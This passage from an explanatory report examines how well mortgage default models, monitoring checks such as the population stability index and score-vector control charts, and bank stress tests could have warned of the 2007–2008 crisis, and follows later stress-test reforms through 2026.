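One objection is that some borrowers counted as middle-class may have overstated their incomes, a practice Mian and Sufi studied. That could affect the results by income, but it can't easily explain the rise in defaults among borrowers with high credit scores, which come from credit bureaus and not from the applicant. Subprime loans were still far more dangerous. Palmer notes that they made up only 13 percent of outstanding mortgages but more than half of foreclosures from 2006 to 2008. Subprime borrowers could have suffered most of the early damage even though defaults rose among all kinds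 of borrowers.

### Why the studies disagree about models that knew the prices

Researchers have given several default models the actual path of house prices, and they disagree about how well the models then worked. The studies used different loans and fitted their models to different years:

| Study | Loans | Data used to fit the model | Result with actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame and colleagues | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 30-year fixed-rate | Loans made in 1979–1997 | 75 to 80% too few defaults in 2007 and 2008 |
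| An and colleagues | Subprime, fixed-rate | Loans made in 2003 | Over 40% too few for 2006 loans |
| Gerardi and colleagues | Subprime, securitized | Records through 2004 | A large increase in foreclosures, but smaller than the real one |
| Rajan and colleagues | Subprime, securitized | Loans made in 1997–2005 | About 18% too few for 2006 loans |
| Kiefer and Mayock | Home purchases, most of the market | Loans made in 2006 | 12% too few for 2007 loans |
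| Kiefer and Mayock | Home purchases, most of the market | Loans made in 2004–2016, except 2007 | 4% too few for 2007 loans |

The errors generally shrink as the data used to fit the model include more of the crash. Rajan and colleagues' error of 18 percent (6.1 points out of an actual default rate of 33.2 percent) comes from a model fitted partly to 2005 loans. The two-year records of those loans run into 2007, when prices were already falling, so no lender could have had them in 2006. An and colleagues' model was fitted only to 2003 loans, which contained much less information about falling prices. OFHEO's old data included regional crashes, but its model used a crude measure of the risk of being underwater.

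Soft information also mattered more for low-documentation subprime borrowers than for Fannie Mae's typical customer, so a study of subprime loans should find more error left after accounting for house prices. Rajan and colleagues used house prices averaged over whole states, so any defaults caused by local prices falling more than the state average would look like a failure of lending standards.

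Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good prediction. Gerardi and colleagues asked whether a model would have warned investors of large losses, while Rajan and colleagues asked whether it still made systematic errors. A model that predicts 82 percent of defaults does well by the first standard and badly by the second. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledged that their models often predicted too few defaults. They could not tell whether this was because lending standards had slipped in ways the data did not record or because their formula for the effect of house prices was wrong, and they wrote that no other research had separated the two explanations.

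The evidence suggests that falling house prices caused more than half of the increase in subprime defaults and that changes in lending caused much of the rest. False entries in loan records probably had a smaller separate effect, though a hidden second lien would have made a borrower more vulnerable to any fall in prices.

### What a lender could have looked for

Checking the model's inputs would have done little to reveal that lenders had stopped collecting soft information, because average credit scores were rising. The effect would show up as more defaults than predicted among low-documentation borrowers, even where house prices were still rising. Interest rates could have given an earlier sign, because they are known on the day of the loan. The standard inputs explained 14 percent of the variation in interest rates in 2000 and already explained 32 percent in 2003. That increase could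 also have meant that lenders were using credit scores more sensibly, so it would have been a reason to investigate, not proof of a problem.

False entries are the easiest of these problems to find before loans default, but finding them requires checking the loan files against another source. A lender that issued both loans on a house could have found the second lien in its own records. False occupancy takes longer to detect. Elul and colleagues identify it by checking whether the borrower's address has changed a year after the loan and whether the borrower has more than one first mortgage. They suggest that lenders or regulators audit loans after origination.

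While house prices are rising, recent loan data barely show how much defaults depend on them. Even if the inputs are accurate, the lenders are careful and the predictions are close to the actual number of defaults, the model may still fail when prices fall. A lender can estimate the damage in advance by running the model with an assumed fall in prices, preferably after fitting it to data from a place where prices have fallen before, such as Massachusetts. But loan records can't show how likely a fall is, so the bank that published the 2005 analysis could not have used them to check whether its 5 percent estimate was too low.

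## Would routine monitoring have given warning in time?

Monitoring a default model can show that it no longer fits the loans a lender is making, though it can't show how likely house prices are to fall. The difficulty is timing, because a lender knows the credit scores of this month's borrowers at once but has to wait a year or more to learn how many of them default.

### Comparing new borrowers with old ones

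The population stability index (PSI) avoids the wait because it uses only the inputs. It measures how far the mix of borrowers has moved since the lender built the model, and it is the most widely used check of its kind, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). The lender sorts borrowers into bands, for example by credit score, and calculates

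PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of borrowers in band i when the lender built the model, and aᵢ is the share now. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one.

Suppose a lender starts with five equal bands and then takes on more borrowers with low scores:

| Score band | Share at development | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
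|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 28% | 0.027 |
| Second | 20% | 24% | 0.007 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 16% | 0.009 |
| Highest | 20% | 12% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.084 |

The PSI is 0.084, so the lender would count the population as stable, although the lowest band has grown by 40 percent. If the bands default at rates of 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1 percent, the overall default rate has risen from 6.0 to 7.4 percent. The PSI also does not reflect the direction of the shift, so it would still be 0.084 if the borrowers had moved toward high scores by the same amounts.

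The PSI would have given some odd results on loans from the boom. The low-documentation share of Rajan and colleagues' subprime loans rose from about 25 to 45 percent, which gives a PSI of 0.18, only a "small" change. In Kiefer and Mayock's home-purchase data, the fixed-rate share rose from 58 percent in 2004 to 90 percent in 2007. That gives a PSI of 0.60, far above the alarm threshold, even though fixed-rate loans are usually considered safer.

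Checking each input separately can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose half of a lender's loans have low documentation and half have no down payment. If the two are unrelated, a quarter of the loans have both. If the lender starts combining them in the same loans, that share rises to half, but neither input's PSI changes. The industry called this risk layering, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *Risk-Layering Caused Defaults in Recent Vintage Subprime MBS Despite Higher Credit Scores* (April 2007) blamed it for defaults on recent loans.

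None of these checks can detect concept shift, because the formula doesn't use outcomes. In the hypothetical pool from the first section, the share of risky borrowers doubled from 20 to 40 percent, which gives a PSI of 0.20. When default rates then rise to two and a half times their old level, the model's predictions are 60 percent too low, but the PSI stays at 0.20.

Credit scores could therefore stay stable while lending became riskier. Joseph Breeden, who ran a company that sold loan-forecasting models, recalled in National Mortgage Professional's *The U.S. Mortgage Crisis* (2011) that managers pointed to flat scores as proof that they had not lowered their standards. He said the usual plan for 2006 was to lend 40 percent more without lowering the minimum score. Staff could meet that target by taking risks the score did not measure. Similarly, New Century suddenly began making many interest-only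 loans in 2004. According to *Going for broke* (2010), a study of its lending, these loans were riskier even though they went to borrowers with high incomes and high credit scores.

### Following each vintage as it ages

A vintage curve shows what share of a vintage has defaulted by each age, such as 6, 12 or 24 months. Comparing vintages at the same age matters because loans take time to go bad. Suppose 1 percent of loans default in their first year and 5 percent in their second, and a lender holds only loans in their first or second year. With steady lending, 3 percent of its loans default each year. If lending grows by 40 percent a year, the overall default rate falls to 2.7 percent because more of the loans are new. If default rates in every vintage then rose by one-eighth, the overall rate would only return to 3 percent, while vintage curves would show the increase immediately.

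A lender can compare the model's predicted defaults with actual defaults at each loan age and track the expected-versus-actual error (EvA). This error is hard to interpret for small vintages. If the model predicts 20 defaults among 1,000 loans, chance alone typically moves the number by about four, so 25 defaults would be weak evidence that the model is wrong. Among 100,000 loans, 2,500 defaults instead of 2,000 would be far more than chance could explain, provided that the loans default independently.

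However, loans are all exposed to the same economy. If the average default rate is 2 percent and the correlation is 0.05 in the formula used for mortgage pools, the rate is about 1.8 percent in a typical year and 3.0 percent when the economy is one standard deviation worse. A large lender could therefore be certain that defaults had risen without knowing whether the model's weights were out of date or the economy was bad that year.

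The longer the lender waits, the more defaults it can count, but the more new loans it makes in the meantime. The table shows when each vintage's records became complete:

| Year of loan | 6-month records | 12-month records | 24-month records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | June 2005 | December 2005 | December 2006 |
| 2005 | June 2006 | December 2006 | December 2007 |
| 2006 | June 2007 | December 2007 | December 2008 |

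Breeden says delinquencies usually peak two to four years after a loan is made, so simple reports in 2005 did not yet show how weak the 2004 loans were. Tracking each month's loans as a separate vintage gives earlier results, since loans made in January 2006 had six-month records by July.

Early payment defaults give warning sooner still. Definitions vary, but the term refers to borrowers who fall seriously behind within the first few months. A borrower who stops paying so soon has had little time to lose a job or see the house lose value, so a rise in these defaults suggests that something was wrong with the loans from the start. Borrowers may have overstated their income, or lenders may have approved payments that borrowers could never afford. The measure is less useful for slower problems, because a borrower who can manage the low introductory payments may look safe for two years.

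### Bad loans that rising prices hid

Outcome monitoring identifies bad loans by their defaults, but during the boom many struggling borrowers sold or refinanced instead. Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2008), in *Did Prepayments Sustain the Subprime Market?*, found extremely high rates of early repayment on subprime loans made from 1998 to 2005. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers get into trouble. The lender records only 5 defaults if house prices are rising and 15 of them refinance, but 20 if prices stop rising and nobody can refinance. A lender that also counted borrowers who were behind on payments when they refinanced would have had an earlier warning than one that counted only defaults.

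The alternative is to estimate what defaults would have been without the price rise. In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011) adjusted the performance of subprime loans for differences in borrowers, loan terms and economic conditions. After this adjustment, loan quality had worsened for six straight years before the crisis. They conclude that problems could have been detected long before the crisis and that the firms securitizing the loans were somewhat aware of the decline.

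Whether a lender could have made the same adjustment in 2005 depends on how well it could estimate the effect of house prices. Suppose loans made in 2001 and 2004 both have a default rate of 10 percent, but prices for the 2004 loans ended up 10 percent higher relative to what the borrowers paid. If a price difference of that size cuts defaults by a third, the 2004 loans would have had a 15 percent default rate under 2001 conditions, so they are 50 percent worse. If it cuts defaults by a tenth, the adjusted rate is about 11 percent, and the 2004 loans are only slightly worse. Data from a boom contain little evidence about which estimate is right.

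There is also a mathematical problem in separating loan quality from economic conditions. Analysts often split a default rate into effects of the loan's age, its vintage and the calendar date:

log(default rate) = f(age) + g(vintage) + h(date)

The date always equals the vintage plus the age. Adding c × age to the age effect f and c × vintage to the vintage effect g, and subtracting c × date from the date effect h, therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. A steady decline in loan quality, masked by a steadily improving economy, fits the data exactly as well as constant quality in a constant economy. To choose between these explanations, an analyst needs outside information, such as house prices and unemployment, and must assume that it captures the economy's effect.

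This may be one reason that estimates differ on when loan quality began to fall. The Cleveland Fed's *Ten Myths about Subprime Mortgages* (2009) reports that new loans got worse every year from 2001 to 2007, Breeden puts the start in late 2003, and the study *Subprime mortgage default* puts it in late 2004. Breeden also saw the decline in car loans, credit cards and student loans. He attributes part of it to cautious borrowers dropping out when interest rates and house prices rise, which leaves lenders with riskier applicants who may have the same credit scores. He says his company's method predicted the crisis by December 2005, but he made that claim after the crisis, while promoting the method, and gives no figures for the forecast.

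### Tracking the model's weights

A model can predict the total number of defaults correctly even after concept shift, a change in how borrowers' characteristics relate to default. Suppose a model predicts 40 defaults among 1,000 borrowers with small down payments and 20 among 1,000 with large ones. If 50 and 10 default instead, the total is still 60, so comparing expected with actual total defaults shows no error, although down payments now matter much more than the model assumes.

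Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, developed a control chart that can detect such changes. A control chart plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. Their statistic is based on the score vector, which is unrelated to a credit score. For a logit model, borrower i's score vector is

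sᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ) × xᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the predicted probability of default, and xᵢ is the list of inputs, with an extra 1 for the model's constant. Each entry shows whether the borrower's outcome would raise or lower one of the weights if the lender refitted the model. In the example, the entries for a small down payment add up to 50 − 40 = 10, which would raise that weight.

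On the data used to fit an ordinary logit model, every entry averages exactly zero, for the same reason that the EvA does. If the link between inputs and defaults stays the same, the averages should remain near zero for new borrowers too. The chart tests this with a moving average that gives recent outcomes more weight:

zₜ = λ × sₜ + (1 − λ) × zₜ₋₁

With λ at 0.001, the average reflects roughly the last 1,000 customers. The next step combines all its entries into a single number:

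T² = (zₜ − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (zₜ − s̄)

s̄ is the average score vector in a comparison period, and Σ records how much the entries normally vary and how they move together. T² is therefore large when the moving average is far from normal in any direction. The lender sets the alarm limit at a value that T² rarely exceeded in the comparison period, such as once in every 1,000 observations.

Zhang and colleagues tested the chart on 196,587 customers of a major credit card company, 1.8 percent of whom defaulted within nine months of opening an account. They fitted a logit model with ten inputs to data from 2003 to 2005, used data from 2006 to set the chart's limit, and monitored the model from January 2007 to August 2008. T² stayed above the limit from about March 2007. A chart of the model's classification errors did not consistently raise an alarm until about January 2008, ten months later. A small neural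 network gave similar results.

These dates already account for the time needed to learn who defaulted, because defaulters entered the data on the day they defaulted and everyone else entered nine months after opening an account. But each day's defaulters had therefore opened their accounts more recently than the customers they were compared with, so a sudden change in the number of new accounts could also have moved the chart.

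The classification-error chart was a weak baseline. To count errors, the researchers labeled each customer as a predicted defaulter or non-defaulter, using a cutoff that made the model about equally accurate for customers who defaulted and those who didn't. If the model classifies 70 percent of each group correctly, its error rate is 30 percent whether 2 or 4 percent of customers default. A chart built this way would barely change during a general rise in defaults like the one in the mortgage market.

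The charts for individual weights make a better case for the method. The score-vector entry for the model's constant is simply actual minus predicted defaults, with extra weight on defaulters in this test. That entry showed no obvious upward drift. But the inputs are correlated, so a change in one weight can hide a change in another. The researchers corrected for this by estimating how much each weight itself had changed:

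change in weights ≈ I⁻¹ × average score vector

The correction uses the information matrix, I, which measures how changes in the weights affect the score vector. After this correction, the constant was consistently above its normal value from about June 2006, so customers with the same recorded traits had become more likely to default. The weight on an older risk score was falling, which meant the score had become less useful. The drift in 2006 also affected the data used to set the alarm limit, which probably made the limit too high and delayed the alarm.

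### False alarms

A chart that raises too many false alarms soon loses its value. Zhang and colleagues note that a change in the mix of borrowers can push T² over its limit even if the link to defaults stays the same, because the score vectors become more variable. The charts for individual weights are less prone to this. Setting the limit also takes a lot of data. In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley (2025) tried the original procedure with 2,000 training cases and a target false-alarm rate of 0.001. The actual rate rose above 0.06, more than 60 times the target. They found that the original method needs at least 10,000 cases to set a limit that strict. The credit card company probably had that many, but a small lender might not.

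Their solution is to draw many random samples from the training data, refit the model to each, and measure how much T² varies when nothing has changed. This kept the false-alarm rate close to the target with the same 2,000 cases. The method works for logit models and neural networks, but not directly for random forests and other models built from decision trees.

Fixed thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) ignore sample size. With five equal bands and 100 borrowers, chance alone pushes the PSI above about 0.095 one time in 20. With 10,000 borrowers, the corresponding value is about 0.001. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) reports simulations in which one input had changed enough to put its average PSI above the 0.25 threshold, but 27.5 percent of the samples still fell below it.

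*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes replacing the thresholds with a statistical test that has a known false-alarm rate. But large lenders would then get alarms about trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. A standard test finds this change statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.15 percent, but few lenders would rebuild a model because of it. A lender needs to know both whether a change is real and whether it is large enough to matter.

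### Separating the two kinds of shift

An alarm is more useful if it tells the lender what has changed. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, measure the total shift and divide it into a part from the inputs and a part from their link to the outcome. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The PSI is closely related, being the sum of the KL divergence in both directions. The method relies on an exact identity:

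KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y | x)

The researchers mix old and new records and train a classifier to identify which period each one came from. The easier this is, the more the data have changed. A classifier trained only on the inputs estimates the first term on the right, and one trained on the outcomes as well estimates the total. Subtracting the first estimate from the second leaves the concept shift. To check whether this shift could be due to chance, they simulate new outcomes from a model fitted to both periods together and see how often the simulated shift is as large as the one they measured.

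They applied this to Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, using 20,000 people a month. The inputs shifted from the beginning. From February 2020, the total shift grew faster than the shift in inputs, so the link between the inputs and late payment was changing too. The researchers suspect the cause was pandemic relief for borrowers, such as longer payment periods and lower interest rates, which would have made borrowers safer than their records suggested.

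The size of a shift doesn't show how much error it causes. In the hypothetical pool, the change in the mix of borrowers accounts for 69 percent of the KL divergence but causes no error in the model's predictions. The change in default rates accounts for the other 31 percent and causes all of the error. The method also needs outcomes for the new borrowers. In the Brazilian data, the outcome was whether a person fell 30 days behind within three months, so a lender could have analyzed the February records in May. With a two-year default measure, it would have had to wait until 2022.

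### What lenders could have known in 2005, 2006 and 2007

Rajan and colleagues' default model, fitted to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, gives a rough idea of what simple expected-versus-actual tracking would have shown. Once the two-year records for each vintage were complete, a lender could have calculated the model's error and corrected the next forecast by the same proportion. Without correction, the model forecast a default rate of 7.7 percent for loans made in 2006.

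| At the end of | Latest vintage with two-year records | EvA for that vintage | Corrected forecast for 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2003 | −42 | 13% |
| 2006 | 2004 | −56 | 18% |
| 2007 | 2005 | −70 | 25% |

The actual rate was 33.2 percent. By the end of 2005, the lender would have seen the error grow from one vintage to the next while house prices were still rising. That was a strong reason to tighten lending or charge more for risk. But even the corrected forecast would have been 60 percent too low, because it assumed the error would stop growing.

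This calculation assumes that the lender kept the model's weights fixed. A lender that refitted its model every year would have absorbed part of the drift into the new weights and seen smaller errors. Refitting improves the forecasts but makes the trend harder to notice, so it helps to keep an old version running for comparison. The loans also came from many lenders, and a single lender with a smaller or different portfolio might have seen a less regular pattern.

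Some warning signs in 2006 were visible without a model. At Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, the share of subprime loans behind on payments rose from 11.3 percent at the end of 2004 to 15.2 percent at the end of 2005. It reached 19 percent a year later, according to Inman's *Damn early payment defaults full steam ahead* (2007). These figures cover all the subprime loans Countrywide serviced, so part of the increase could have come from loans getting older. Vintage curves would have separated this effect from a decline in loan quality, and the first loans of 2006 had six-month records by July, around the time house prices peaked. A lender that acted then could still have avoided many of the loans it made in late 2006 and 2007.

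By early 2007 the evidence was much harder to dismiss. New Century announced it would restate its 2006 results because of expected losses on bad loans it had been forced to buy back. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the company had ignored earlier warnings about the quality of its loans. In April, the month New Century went bankrupt, Inside Mortgage Finance reported that credit scores had become less predictive of defaults on recent subprime loans, a direct sign of concept shift.

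Other results came too late to prevent much. If OFHEO had refitted its model every quarter, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would first have fallen short in the fourth quarter of 2007. Demyanyk and Van Hemert finished the first draft of their study that October. HousingWire's *Early Payment Defaults on 2007 Subprime Vintage Hit 11.2 Percent* cites an analyst who found that defaults on subprime loans made in 2007 reached 11.2 percent in November. The analyst later reported that, at ten months old, these loans were defaulting at twice the rate of 2006 loans.

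## Could stress tests have prepared lenders for the fall in house prices?

Unlike monitoring, a stress test can estimate losses before borrowers miss payments. Large banks ran stress tests before 2008, but most of them assumed small shocks. According to *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), a review by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, even the scenarios that banks called "severe" usually produced estimated losses of much less than three months' earnings. A bank that expects to lose so little in its worst case has little reason to hold more capital or make fewer loans.

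### Why the scenarios were mild

One reason was the data. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), a speech to risk managers, Haldane, then responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, compared the British economy from 1998 to 2007 with much longer records. The table shows the standard deviation of each series, in percentage points. The long-run figures start in 1857, except those for house prices, which start in 1954.

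| UK series | 1998–2007 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Retail price inflation | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Earnings growth | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| House price growth | 5.8 | 9.2 |

In the calm decade from 1998 to 2007, house prices varied less than usual and rose faster, by an average of 11.6 percent a year compared with 8.8 percent since 1954. If yearly price changes followed a bell curve with that decade's average and spread, a 10 percent fall would happen about once in 10,000 years, compared with about once in 50 years using the average and spread since 1954.

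British regulators required banks to simulate the kind of shock that comes once in 25 years. As of 2007, the worst growth rate in the previous 25 years was −1.4 percent. Over the full record, the worst rate in a 25-year period averaged −3.8 percent. The British economy shrank by more than 4 percent in 2009, so a bank that used the full record would have simulated a shock close to the real one.

Some firms trusted their models even as events contradicted them. In August 2007, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the firm was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Haldane points out that, under a bell curve, a daily loss of only 7.26 standard deviations should happen about once in the age of the universe. A wrong model is a much more likely explanation for several days of even larger moves.

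Banks also had little incentive to run severe stress tests, and longer records would not have changed that. Before the crisis, British officials asked a group of banks why their tests were so mild. One banker answered that nobody gained by running a severe test and showing it to management, because in a shock that large the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. This is one anecdote, but the Basel Committee also found that risk managers at many banks struggled to get senior managers to accept severe scenarios, and that boards often dismissed such scenarios as implausible.

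Many banks also tested each business separately. The Basel Committee notes that retail lenders at some banks were cutting back on subprime mortgages while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same loans. A test of the whole bank could have brought the two groups together.

### How each kind of stress test works

Take a hypothetical lender with $100 billion of mortgages and $4 billion of capital. If house prices stay flat, 4 percent of its loans default, and it loses 20 percent of the balance on each. Every 10 percent fall in prices multiplies the default rate by 1.5, which is Palmer's estimate for subprime loans, and adds 10 points to the loss on each default. The total loss is

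loss = balance × default rate × loss per default

If prices fall 20 percent, the default rate is 9 percent and the loss per default is 40 percent, so the lender loses $3.6 billion.

A sensitivity test changes one input in steps and recalculates the loss each time. The middle column of this table is a sensitivity test for house prices. The last column repeats the test with a default model that underestimates how strongly borrowers respond, multiplying the default rate by only 1.2 for each 10 percent fall in prices.

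| Fall in house prices | Loss, response of 1.5 | Loss, response of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 10% | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 20% | $3.6 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 30% | $6.8 billion | $3.5 billion |

Any lender could have run this test in 2005, because it doesn't require an example of a national price fall or an estimate of how likely one is. But it leaves out everything else that would happen at the same time, such as rising unemployment.

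A historical scenario includes those other changes because it copies a past crisis. The lender records how house prices, unemployment and interest rates moved in that crisis and applies the same changes to its current loans. Recent national data contained no large fall in house prices, so an American lender would have had to use a regional bust, as OFHEO did, the Great Depression, or a foreign crisis. The Basel Committee found that historical scenarios also missed the risks of new products and underestimated how long trouble would last.

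In a hypothetical scenario, a bank's experts describe events that haven't happened. For example, house prices fall nationwide, unemployment rises, and investors stop buying mortgage securities, so the bank has to keep loans it had planned to sell just as its existing loans are losing money. Staff then put numbers on each event and estimate the total loss. Lenders could easily have tested a national fall in house prices this way, but the test would have helped only if management took it seriously. The investment bank that correctly predicted large subprime losses if prices fell gave that scenario a probability of only 5 percent.

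A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to its causes. Its users don't have to agree in advance on how bad a scenario should be:

1. Define failure. For the hypothetical lender, this means losing all $4 billion of its capital.
2. List what could cause a loss that large, such as falling house prices or job losses.
3. Calculate how large each shock would have to be. House prices alone would have to fall by about 22 percent. If job losses also doubled the default rate, a fall of about 11 percent would be enough.
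4. Ask whether those shocks are plausible, and what the lender could do now to survive them.

National house prices later fell by almost 18 percent on the government's index. A lender that had calculated the 11 percent figure would have known that an ordinary recession and a modest fall in prices could together ruin it. Its managers could still have called that combination far-fetched. The Basel Committee says that before the crisis most senior managers saw little value in reverse stress tests because the events seemed unlikely.

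All these methods depend on a default model. With the weaker response in the last column of the table, the reverse test puts the price fall that would wipe out the lender at 34 percent instead of 22. The lender would then appear to survive a 30 percent fall that would actually wipe it out. A model fitted only to boom years could easily make this mistake, so the lender would also have needed older data like the Massachusetts records, or a large safety margin.

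### Did firms with better stress tests lose less?

In the autumn of 2007, supervisors from five countries compared 11 of the world's largest banks and securities firms. Most of the firms' losses came from subprime securities, including CDO tranches. According to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), the firms that fared better used more effective stress tests, with more scenario analysis, and could quickly change the assumptions in their risk models.

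The comparison is observational, so it can't show that stress tests caused the better firms' smaller losses. Those firms also shared information more widely, valued complex securities more skeptically and controlled their borrowing and cash more closely. Any of these practices, or a decision to buy fewer CDOs, could explain the smaller losses. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged the firms' practices, and they finished their work before the worst of the crisis.

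But the finding is plausible, and it suggests that stress tests help only if the results reach people who can act on them. The Basel Committee reached a similar conclusion about banks that were heavily exposed to the crisis but came through it comparatively well. Their senior managers took an active interest in the tests and used the results in strategic decisions.

### The US bank stress test of 2009

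In February 2009, Haldane called for authorities to give all banks the same scenarios and for banks to publish the results. The United States did both within three months. The Federal Reserve and other regulators gave the 19 largest US bank holding companies two economic scenarios. In the worse one, house prices fell another 22 percent in 2009, and unemployment averaged 8.9 percent that year and 10.3 percent in 2010. Each bank estimated its losses and income for the two years, and supervisors checked the estimates against their own models and against the other banks' estimates.

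The supervisors then calculated how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010, and in May they published the results for each bank. Total losses in the worse scenario were about $600 billion, and ten banks had to add a combined $75 billion of capital. The Treasury promised to supply any capital the banks couldn't raise from investors, so supervisors could publish a bad result without leaving the bank to collapse.

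The scenario was a poor forecast. Unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009, higher than in the "worse" case, while house prices fell far less than 22 percent. This mattered little because the test was meant to show investors that the banks could survive a deep recession. But the test is weak evidence that a similar one would have worked in 2006, because by 2009 house prices were already falling and regulators no longer had to persuade anyone that they could.

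A 2010 law required annual stress tests of large banks. The Federal Reserve now runs its own models on detailed data from each bank. Since 2020 it has used the results to set a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, which a bank must hold on top of its minimum capital. If a bank's capital falls from 12 to 9 percent of those assets in the test, and a year of planned dividends would reduce it by another 0.5 points, its buffer is 3.5 percent.

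The tests now include a fall in house prices before one has begun. The 2026 scenario, which covers 32 banks, has house prices falling by about 30 percent, much more than OFHEO's 11 percent. Commercial property prices fall by 39 percent and unemployment peaks at 10 percent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

### The pandemic and the bank failures of 2023

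In February 2020, the Federal Reserve published a stress-test scenario in which unemployment rose to 10 percent by the autumn of 2021. Actual unemployment reached almost 15 percent in April 2020. In June, the Federal Reserve added three pandemic scenarios in which unemployment peaked at between 15.6 and 19.5 percent. In these scenarios, the 34 banks tested lost between $560 billion and $700 billion on loans, and their combined capital ratio fell from 12 percent to between 7.7 and 9.5 percent. The Federal Reserve then capped dividends and temporarily barred large banks from buying back their own shares.

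The large banks came through the pandemic with plenty of capital, but it did not fully test the models. Government payments and permission to postpone loan payments kept many people who had lost their jobs from defaulting, so the link between unemployment and default changed again, this time in the banks' favor. House prices also rose, rather than falling 28 percent as they did in the February scenario. The extra scenarios were still useful because they let the Federal Reserve check the banks against a shock missing from the original scenario.

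In the spring of 2023, rising interest rates contributed to the failures of three sizable US banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic. Silicon Valley Bank had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. Under rules the Federal Reserve loosened in 2019, the bank was not due for its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. The test would probably have missed the danger anyway. The 2022 scenario was a deep recession with short-term interest rates staying near zero, but the Federal Reserve raised its key rate by more than four percentage points that year. The test also measured losses of capital, but the immediate cause of failure was a run, in which customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day.

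A simple reverse test could have found the weakness. The bank had about $16 billion of equity and about $91 billion of bonds that it planned to hold until they matured. Each one-point rise in interest rates cut the bonds' market value by roughly 6 percent, or $5.5 billion, so a rise of about three points would produce a paper loss large enough to wipe out the equity. The bank could avoid recording that loss as long as it never had to sell the bonds. A run was an obvious way it could be forced to sell, because most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance.

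The bank's own models had shown that it was taking too much interest-rate risk. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure found that managers responded by changing an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk. A more severe official scenario would have done little to prevent this.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

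The Federal Reserve long kept many details of its stress-test models private, partly so that banks could not tailor their loans to the test. In December 2024 it announced plans to open up the process, and the same month groups representing large banks sued for more transparency and a say in the rules. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later complained that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

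In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its equations, variables and assumptions, and asking for public comment each year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. It finalized the changes on September 30, 2026, by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the final rules. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two test results. The Federal Reserve expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their overall level much. Until 2027, the banks keep their existing buffers (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026).

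Supporters of disclosure argue that outside experts can find mistakes only in models they can see. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association say that public comment will make the test more accurate and let banks plan their capital more carefully. Another argument is that, in fairness, a private company should be able to check how the government reached a result that determines how much capital the company must hold.

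The main objection is that banks will choose their loans to suit the test. Suppose the model predicts a 4 percent loss on each of two kinds of loan, but in a real crisis one would lose 3 percent and the other 8 percent. A bank with equal amounts of both would lose 5.5 percent. If it learns that the model treats them alike, it can switch entirely to the riskier kind, which pays more interest. Its loss in a crisis would then rise to 8 percent, while the test would still predict 4 percent. If every bank does the same, they will all hold the same underestimated risk. OFHEO's published model created the same opportunity, though Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac seem to have made little use of it.

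The new timetable may keep banks from rearranging their loans to suit that year's scenario. The proposal moved the date of the balance sheet used in the test from December 31 to September 30, according to a Federal Reserve memo (2025), and set October 15 as the deadline for publishing the draft scenarios (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). If the Federal Reserve publishes them close to that deadline, the balance sheet date will already have passed. Banks will still know the models, though, and can guess that next year's scenario will look similar.

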